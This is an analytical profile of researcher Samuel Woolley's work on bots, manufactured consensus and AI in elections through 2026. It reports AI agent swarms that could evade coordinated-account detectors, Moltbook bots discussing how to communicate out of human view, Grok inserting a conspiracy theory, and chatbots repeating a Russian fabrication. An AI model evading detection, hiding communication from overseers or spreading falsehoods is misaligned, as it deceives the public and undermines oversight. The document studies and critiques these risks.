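In his 2023 interview with Democracy Paradox, Woolley distinguished simple bots, which pick messages from a fixed list and send them on a timer, from AI bots, which can use what people write to them to produce new messages. He also said that automation is a matter of degree, because a person can take over a bot account at any time. If so, part of the dispute about bot detection comes from forcing mixed accounts into one of two categories. Woolley added that AI bots mostly failed to understand sarcasm and humor, which was fair for the bots he had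 studied but is out of date for current language models.

### *Manufacturing Consensus*

*Manufacturing Consensus* (Yale University Press, 2023) is the most important of the three books. It extends the argument of Woolley's dissertation with more than eight years of fieldwork, including interviews in North America, Europe, North Africa and the Middle East. He found former campaign workers through LinkedIn, and spoke to former employees of social media companies and people in prison for online manipulation. Before 2016, many operators talked because they were proud of their tricks. Later ones were more careful, though Woolley still heard a lot of bragging.

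The title alters that of *Manufacturing Consent* (1988), in which Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky argue that powerful interests shape the news through five "filters": media ownership, advertising, reliance on official sources, organized complaints, and anticommunism or fear. Woolley adds a sixth, the automated and anonymous manipulation of social media, according to Park's review *Samuel Woolley, Manufacturing Consensus* (International Journal of Communication, 2026). Small groups can also try this newer kind of propaganda because it needs only accounts, whereas the older kind needed control of newspapers or broadcasters. Woolley calls this the "democratization of propaganda," somewhat tongue in cheek, because such propaganda often controls other people's speech and so isn't really democratic.

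The process starts when an operator uses bots, sock puppets or paid influencers to inflate activity around a person or idea. Suppose 500 coordinated accounts each post about a candidate 60 times in one day, producing 30,000 posts, and 10,000 people with no connection to the operation post twice each, producing 20,000. The coordinated accounts are just under 5 percent of the total but have written 60 percent of the posts.

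A platform's ranking system then treats this activity as popularity and shows the topic to real users on its trends page. In Factal's *Samuel Woolley wants you to read to the end of this article* (2020), Woolley said bot builders had told him that the accounts only have to fool the algorithm.

How well this works depends on what the ranking system counts. In the example, the operation multiplies the number of posts by two and a half but raises the number of active accounts only from 10,000 to 10,500, so it would barely affect a system that counts accounts. The operator would need 15,000 accounts to make up 60 percent of the total. Platforms can therefore make manipulation harder by changing what they count, without identifying any bots, although operators can respond by creating or renting more accounts.

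Journalists then look at the same trends to decide what to cover. Woolley's example is a conspiracy theory that David Hogg, a student who survived the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, was a paid actor. Bots and sock puppets promoted the claim, it reached the top of YouTube's trending list, and news outlets wrote about it. Coverage lends a claim importance even when the reporter tries to debunk it. Several operators told Woolley that their goal was to get a well-known person or outlet to repeat a message.

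Finally, real people join in, because the idea now looks popular or at least worth discussing. Many who repeat a false story at this stage believe it, so disinformation becomes misinformation. Their posts raise the numbers further and give the platform and the press more genuine activity to respond to. The operator may no longer need the original accounts.

Woolley often illustrates the whole sequence with the 2010 special election for Ted Kennedy's Senate seat in Massachusetts. Tea Party activists in Iowa used automated accounts, documented by the researchers Metaxas and Mustafaraj, to spread the charge that the Democrat, Martha Coakley, was anti-Catholic. Other users and then news organizations picked it up, and Coakley lost. The timing doesn't show that the campaign caused her loss, a point Woolley's retellings tend to blur.

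The numbers in the invented example have the same limit, because they measure only visibility, or how much of a conversation an operation occupies. The figure would still be 60 percent if all 10,000 real users ignored the coordinated posts or were posting to mock them. To measure persuasion, a researcher would have to find out who saw the posts and compare their later opinions with those of similar people who didn't.

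The Association of Internet Researchers gave the book its Nancy Baym Annual Book Award in 2024. Park calls it "rigorous and timely" and praises its portraits of operators, but strongly criticizes Woolley for declining to measure bot activity, which leaves readers unable to tell how large these campaigns are compared with genuine political movements. Interviews with operators can establish that the 500 accounts in the example exist, but provide little evidence of whether 10,000 or 10 million other people were talking. Park also finds little in the book on TikTok, generative AI or encrypted apps. Woolley and Inga Trauthig, a colleague at the Texas lab, have a contract with the University of Chicago Press for a book on encrypted apps.

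### Does online propaganda change minds?

While Woolley was finishing the book, critics began to argue that his field had exaggerated the problem it studied. Joseph Bernstein, then a reporter at BuzzFeed News, made the best-known case in Harper's Magazine in September 2021. He called the researchers, journalists and foundations working on the problem "Big Disinfo." In a passage that beSpacific reprinted, he argued that they treat bad information like cigarettes, as something that harms whoever consumes it, without having shown that it does.

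Techdirt's *Most Information About Disinformation Is Misinformation* quotes much of the evidence. One study of thousands of Facebook users found that more than 90 percent had never shared an article from a fake news site. Another estimated that the fake news in its database would have changed the 2016 vote by hundredths of a percentage point if one fake article was as persuasive as one television campaign ad. A 2018 literature review found that researchers disagreed on basic definitions and couldn't explain why opinions changed.

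Bernstein also pointed out that platforms benefit from the belief that they can manipulate people, because that is what they sell to advertisers. He gave the example of Vance Packard's *The Hidden Persuaders*, a 1957 bestseller on advertising psychology. Packard relied on researchers who wanted clients to think they could control consumers.

*Manufacturing Consensus* opens with a man from Woolley's fieldwork, whom he calls Hernan, who sells online promotion to politicians in Mexico and South America. In Texas Public Radio's *Manufacturing consensus and the democratization of propaganda and disinformation* (2022), Woolley said that Hernan claimed millions of hits and could show that people clicked, watched and "actually buy into that." Clicks and views are evidence that people saw the content, but Woolley's evidence that they believed it was mostly the word of Hernan, who had a financial interest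 in the claim.

Bernstein's evidence has gaps too. The estimate for 2016 assumes that a fake article is about as persuasive as an advertisement, which is part of what researchers need to find out. The share of people who post fake articles also doesn't show how many people see them. He has good evidence against the claim that fake news elected Trump, but it doesn't rule out smaller effects, or large ones on particular groups.

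Conor Friedersdorf took up the dispute in The Atlantic six days before Woolley's House testimony, in *How ‘Big Disinformation’ Can Overcome Its Skeptics* (2022). He observed that the idea of disinformation as one of the biggest threats to democracy had become ubiquitous, and listed the universities, foundations and news organizations behind projects on it. The list includes the Ford and Knight foundations, both of which have funded Woolley's work. Woolley counts the article among his press appearances.

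Woolley gave his fullest answer to the criticism in the Tech Policy Press interview. He called questions about whether propaganda changed votes or elected a president "the wrong questions" and said nobody can answer them, because users are anonymous and messages are nearly impossible to follow across the internet. He preferred to study particular groups, such as journalists and activists. In countries such as Turkey, Libya and Myanmar, coordinated accounts have attacked them until some left the platforms or suffered mental health problems. Following Kate Starbird, who studies online rumors at the University of Washington, he also wanted researchers to look at indirect effects, such as how extremists benefit from a campaign. He conceded that the hype around disinformation research was "a little bit overblown," but still called disinformation a massive problem.

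The part about harassment is convincing, because a journalist who closes her account after thousands of threats has been harmed whether or not any reader changed his mind. The claim that broader effects are unanswerable goes too far. Researchers can't trace every message, but they can survey the same people before and after exposure or run experiments. Woolley himself didn't stick to the claim. Two months later he told Democracy Paradox that research confirms a bandwagon effect, in which people pick up content because it looks popular. Showing such an effect on the public requires the kind of evidence he had said was out of reach.

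The evidence since then mostly supports the critics on large, direct effects. Wilde (2024) writes that recent studies have not found a uniform causal link between online media and major changes in attitudes or behavior, though the research is limited in scope and has methodological problems. Effects that are small, or that occur only in some groups, remain possible.

Woolley's narrower claim, that propaganda can change what people talk about, is better supported. Researchers at Clemson University tested it on Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that invents stories and pays influencers to spread them. Two of the researchers, Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, described the results in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). The team tracked 11 false stories about luxury purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his wife. Each story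 contained a word that almost nobody had used alongside his name before, such as "Cartier" or "yacht." The researchers measured the share of X posts mentioning Zelenskyy that also contained the new word, before and after the story appeared. In the following week, the stories made up about 8 percent of all posts about him on average.

The design is clever because the share was close to zero beforehand, so the campaign probably caused nearly all of the increase. Eight percent is a large share of the conversation about a wartime president for a false story about a shopping trip. But the count includes posts that mocked or debunked the stories as well as posts by people who believed them, and it doesn't show whether anyone thought worse of Zelenskyy afterward. Linvill said that the Russians weren't necessarily trying to change beliefs, and that politicians may act on what they think the public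 believes, but the study didn't measure whether any did.

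## The Pittsburgh chair and public positions on AI since 2024

### The chair, the new lab and a forthcoming book

Woolley moved to the University of Pittsburgh in the second half of 2024. In July he still signed an article as a Texas professor, but by late October, when he appeared on the Tech Policy Press podcast episode *Three Perspectives on Generative AI and Elections* (2024), he held the Dietrich chair, an endowed professorship. His University of Pittsburgh profile lists him as the chair's first holder and an associate professor of communication. He very likely still holds the chair. In August 2026 the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body, still listed him at Pittsburgh in its member profile, *Prof. Samuel Woolley*, though without mentioning the chair.

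At Pittsburgh Woolley founded the Communication Technology Research Lab. In November 2025, Tech Policy Press published a series of short essays ahead of the lab's planned symposium on threats to knowledge and American democracy. *The United States is on the Cusp of a Digital Dark Age* (Jackson and Woolley, 2025) opened the series. Woolley wrote it with Dean Jackson, a consultant on democracy and technology who has been his most frequent co-author on AI. They argue that politicians and other powerful people, with help from technology companies, are deliberately starting a dark age for science and education so that a few wealthy ideologues can impose their vision. They point to pressure on universities and to federal workforce cuts, which also remove sources of inconvenient data. The cuts were real, but the essay is very short and offers no evidence of a shared plan behind them.

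In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, which had funded Woolley's first bot research a decade earlier, canceled grants for research on misinformation, his own field. The Trump administration also removed historical and educational material from the White House website. Woolley told The New York Times that removing public records, and people who study influence operations, was "a kind of censorship by omission," a comment that appears in the University of Pittsburgh's *DisInformation Studies Chair Sam Woolley in the News*. "Censorship" is a stretch, because nobody was stopping historians from republishing the material, but official claims do become harder to check when the records and the people who know them are gone.

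According to the same page, he criticized Meta for ending its fact-checking program. He told the German broadcaster ZDF that removing such measures can increase polarization, anger, loneliness and depression. This claim is surprisingly confident, since in 2023 he had called questions about propaganda's broad effects unanswerable.

The University of Chicago Press lists *Encrypted Propaganda* (Trauthig and Woolley, 2027), Woolley's book with Inga Trauthig, for publication in April 2027. They drew on about 180 interviews in fourteen countries with propagandists, activists and other users of chat apps, over four times as many as Woolley had for his dissertation. They treat the apps as tools for free speech as well as channels for propaganda, and one chapter is about diaspora communities that resist it. The book should fill the gap on encrypted apps that Park found in *Manufacturing Consensus*,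 but it is less likely to address Park's complaint about scale, because it too relies on interviews.

### The case against self-regulation

Woolley had argued in *The Reality Game* that AI could not be trusted to police disinformation. In *Self-Regulation Won't Prevent Problematic Political Uses of Generative AI*, a July 2024 article for the legal site Lawfare, Woolley and Trauthig (2024) make a similar argument about the companies and consultants who use AI. They say voluntary rules will not stop political groups from misusing the technology.

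Their main evidence is *Political Machines* (Martin, Jackson and colleagues, 2024), an interview study they both worked on. Between January and April 2024, the team interviewed 21 people, who included eight Democratic and four Republican consultants, three vendors of political AI tools and one candidate (Hendrix, 2024, *How Are Political Campaigners in the US Using Generative AI?*).

Most of the campaigners and vendors said they followed unwritten rules. They would not use AI to spread false content or mislead people about how to vote, and they would tell voters who were talking to a machine. But they disagreed about what the rules covered. Some were excited about AI avatars that could speak for an absent candidate, while others called them misleading. Interviewees also said they would bend the rules when necessary. None admitted to using AI for manipulation, but most worried that their opponents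 would.

Woolley and Trauthig focus mostly on incentives. A campaign that breaks an unwritten rule may gain votes and faces no penalty, and its rivals then feel they have to keep up. Company policies have a similar weakness. OpenAI banned political campaigning with ChatGPT, but Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s presidential campaign used connected Microsoft technology to build a chatbot, which told journalists that Kennedy believed vaccines cause autism. Government rules had gaps too. After a robocall imitated President Biden's voice in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) restricted such calls, but not chatbots. When the FCC proposed disclosure rules for AI in radio and television ads, the chair of the Federal Election Commission disputed its authority.

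They wanted Congress to pass two bills, one requiring disclaimers on political messages substantially made with AI and one banning materially deceptive AI ads. They opposed a general ban on AI in politics and preferred penalties for specific harms such as voter suppression and fraud. They also wanted disclosure to cover data analysis, which voters never see, though it was among the most common uses their interviewees described.

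Twenty-one interviews are enough to show that people in the business had no common standard, but not how many campaigns behaved badly. The 2024 election was fairly encouraging, as Jackson and Harper (2025) concluded in *Promise and Peril* that most misuse did not come from campaigns, after interviewing 20 consultants, vendors and others late that year. Fear of exposure may explain some of this restraint. People on federal campaigns had told Woolley and Trauthig that they avoided using AI to talk to voters because reporters and researchers were watching national races.

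It is also unclear whether state laws work any better. Between 2019 and 2025, twenty-six states enacted laws on deceptive AI content in elections. For *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026), Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber ran detection software on the websites, emails and X posts they could find for 12,977 candidates from 2023 to 2025. Detectable AI content rose significantly, and campaigns frequently failed to disclose it. Candidates in states with such laws did not use measurably less of it overall, although they used modestly less in federal races.

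This is a weak test of whether the laws deter deception. Nearly all of them cover only "materially deceptive" content, and most apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before an election. Gueorguieva and colleagues, however, counted all AI content, including ordinary text on a candidate's website. The disclaimer bill that Woolley and Trauthig favored would cover more of this undisclosed material. But any agency enforcing it would often need software to identify AI-made content, which would lead to false positives, a problem that research on bots also had.

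### The 2025 essay on long-term risks

By 2025 Woolley was focusing less on the next election. In *AI’s Real Dangers for Democracy*, an essay in the October issue of the Journal of Democracy, Jackson and Woolley (2025) argue that AI disrupted the 2024 elections less than many experts predicted. They argue that cheap fakes add little to an already saturated internet, and that nobody needs advanced technology to persuade people of things they already believe. They think the greater dangers are years or decades away and depend on how societies choose to use AI. The essay also appeared in Spanish, as *Los peligros reales de la IA para la democracia* (Jackson and Woolley, 2026).

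One danger is that AI will replace communication between citizens and the people who govern them. Officials could use chatbots to collect voters' opinions, pollsters could fill gaps in their samples with simulated voters, and interest groups could flood public consultations with generated comments. Politicians would then respond to a model of the public, and the public would lose its means of correcting them. Jackson and Woolley's best example, from 2017, predates generative AI. The Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments that year on repealing net neutrality. About a third came from automated accounts created by telecommunications companies and another third from a single computer science student.

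Jackson and Woolley also argue that polls and models cannot replace deliberation. In one set of field experiments, 500 American voters met to discuss divisive issues, and their views moved closer together. Jackson and Woolley infer that legislators who rely on data instead of debate will become more rigid. This is plausible, but the experiments tested ordinary voters rather than legislators. The objection also applies to conventional polling, which politicians have used for decades without ending representative government.

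Jackson and Woolley also warn that AI could concentrate wealth and power. In their account, rich elites tolerate democracy, and the redistribution that voters demand, partly because they need educated workers. If AI can do the work instead, owners of capital earn more, workers lose bargaining power, and elites have less reason to compromise. Elections might continue while a small group makes the important decisions. Inequality and democratic decline could then reinforce each other, and Jackson and Woolley cite research that found inequality to be a strong predictor of democratic breakdown.

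This is probably the most serious of the three risks, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. It depends on AI being able to replace a large share of skilled workers, or at least on elites believing that it can. Elsewhere, Jackson and Woolley describe AI as a technology of uncertain usefulness and cite a paper by Apple researchers suggesting that reasoning models give up on hard problems. If AI stays that limited, most employers will still need their staff. AI's progress since then weakens their doubts about the technology and makes their economic warning more plausible.

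The remaining danger is to sources of trustworthy information. AI summaries answer questions directly, so fewer people visit the websites that did the reporting, and publishers lose income. The New York Times can afford to sue OpenAI over the use of its articles, but a local paper usually can't. As newsrooms shrink, fewer reporters interview witnesses or question officials, work a language model cannot do. Meanwhile, a few companies gain control over the answers people receive. Jackson and Woolley give two examples: Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, which brought up a conspiracy theory about "white genocide" in replies to unrelated questions, and the Chinese model DeepSeek, which refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre.

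Jackson and Woolley recommend that governments adopt AI more slowly, as in a pilot program for state employees in Pennsylvania, and use standard audits of risks and human rights. They suggest tax and labor policies to reduce inequality, and public or philanthropic funding for journalism. They also want policymakers to rely less on people from the AI industry and more on social scientists and humanities scholars. These suggestions are sensible but underdeveloped, because Jackson and Woolley say political will is what's really lacking but don't explain how governments that want to win an AI race would come to want slower adoption.

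The two continued to write about elections. On October 9, 2025, they published an analysis in The Guardian of how AI threatens elections, according to *Will AI Crack the Foundations of Democracy?*, a Review of Democracy podcast recorded the same day. In the essay, too, they compare governing AI to safe driving, which requires watching both the car in front and the bend farther down the road.

### AI fakes in the 2026 midterms

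The 2026 midterms were a better test of AI fakes than the 2024 election because far more fakes appeared. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). One showed a Democratic Senate candidate laughing at a card that read "Celebrate 9/11." A Democratic consultant had told Woolley and Trauthig in 2024 that "the really extremely bad stuff" would come in 2026. The consultant was right about the growth, but there is little sign that the fakes decided any races.

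James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Texas, was among the most deepfaked candidates of the year, and he won. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported for NPR that Republican strategists were still learning how to use AI in ads. Talarico's victory is hard to reconcile with the idea that convincing fakes can easily defeat a candidate, but it doesn't prove that the fakes had no effect. Republicans lost races up and down the ballot, and he might have won by more without the fakes.

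Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, gives reasons to expect small effects in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*. He argues that political views are hard to change and that any message has to compete for scarce attention. He accepts that chatbots can persuade people in experiments, but the participants in a major British study were paid to talk to them. That study found that the chatbots persuaded mainly by packing their answers with information, and that tailoring messages to the individual helped only a little. The small effect of tailoring is a reason to discount what consultants told Woolley and Trauthig about the power of AI microtargeting, which some of the consultants had a financial interest in promoting.

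Simon also thinks the slower danger is the larger one, but for a different reason. He expects governments, parties and news organizations to damage trust in themselves by using AI carelessly, even with good intentions. Trust could also fall merely because people believe AI is corrupting elections. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reported a related worry among experts, that voters would begin to doubt what is real. If they do, a fake can do harm even if nobody believes it, and the number of fakes in one election affects trust in the next. Simon goes further than Woolley in considering elected leaders who break the law a much bigger problem than persuasive AI.

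*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), published in Science in January 2026, makes the strongest case for worrying about influence campaigns sooner. It defines a swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, work toward a shared goal, adapt to people's reactions and need little human supervision. One operator could run thousands of agents across several platforms. Each would write differently, so they would evade detectors that look for suspiciously similar accounts. The agents could also test many versions of a message and spread whichever worked best.

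Their central fear is "synthetic consensus," in which people change their opinions because many apparently independent voices agree. This is very close to Woolley's concept of manufacturing consensus, but more automated. The operators he described could fool a ranking algorithm with crude accounts but needed real people or paid influencers to hold a conversation, whereas a swarm of AI agents could do both.

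Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional. They cite a study of Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, in which 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They expect AI to help overcome the limits of such human-run campaigns, but their evidence that language models can change deep-seated beliefs comes from laboratory settings. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026), Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues wrote that there was still no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect people and AI to run campaigns together first.

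Such mixed operations already exist. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 fabricated stories for outlets around the world. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes Linvill, the Clemson researcher, as saying that legitimate outlets had published some of the work. This kind of deception relies on the weakened newsrooms that Jackson and Woolley worry about.

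An episode in the Texas race makes it even harder to separate election fakes from long-term damage to information. On October 20 a video, probably AI-generated, falsely accused Talarico of sexual misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it on its first day, and researchers traced it to Storm-1516, the Russian campaign that had invented the stories about Zelenskyy's purchases. Jessica Brandt writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that Google's and Microsoft's chatbots repeated the accusation to users the next morning. There were no reliable reports yet, so the chatbots had little to draw on except the false accusation. She thinks the Russians may have benefited from the chatbots without targeting them.

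Xinhua also reports a survey by a foundation for political consultants in which one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race. About two in five had already received election details in an AI search summary, but only 1 percent called AI their most credible source.

Jackson and Woolley were therefore right that fakes alone were unlikely to overturn elections soon. One election can't settle whether they were also right that the slower dangers are greater. But their timing for the information risk looks wrong. They expected serious harm in years or decades, but within about a year chatbots were repeating a Russian fabrication during early voting.

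### Moltbook and the limits of AI

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents (programs that can carry out tasks for their users), opened in late January 2026. It attracted almost two million bots, which complained about their owners, founded religions and discussed how to communicate without humans watching, according to the Cascade Institute's *What we can learn about AI from Moltbook*. Fortune (2026) reported that Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity." The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI improves so fast that people can no longer predict or control it.

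Woolley replied in The Guardian on February 10, 2026, in *No, the human-robot singularity isn’t here*. He wrote that Moltbook was "nothing new," because people had for decades built bots that talk to one another and make outlandish claims. He added that neither the singularity nor artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work) had arrived, and that most researchers thought neither was "remotely close."

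He was right about what Moltbook showed. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes an MIT Technology Review article that attributes many of the viral comments to people posing as bots. Humans also had to set up the real bots and tell them how to behave. When someone has prompted a bot to talk about escaping its owner, that talk is poor evidence that the bot wants to escape. But "nothing new" goes too far, because Moltbook's agents were AI bots, which Woolley himself had distinguished from simple bots in 2023.

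His broader claim that AGI is "not remotely close" is no longer reasonable. By late 2026 AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. AI was also doing a growing share of the research at leading AI companies, which people who expect a singularity think will speed up progress. This does not mean that a singularity has happened, and people still direct much of the work.

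The article's headline also included a call for action to govern AI, and the case for doing so doesn't depend on the forecast. If people are behind the bots, lawmakers can hold them responsible for fraud, harassment or voter suppression, as Woolley and Trauthig proposed in 2024. If agents act with less supervision, harmful acts become harder to trace to a person's instructions, and lawmakers have more reason to place duties on the companies that build and release the agents. Woolley's belief that advanced AI was far away could even weaken his case, because it gives legislators a reason to wait.
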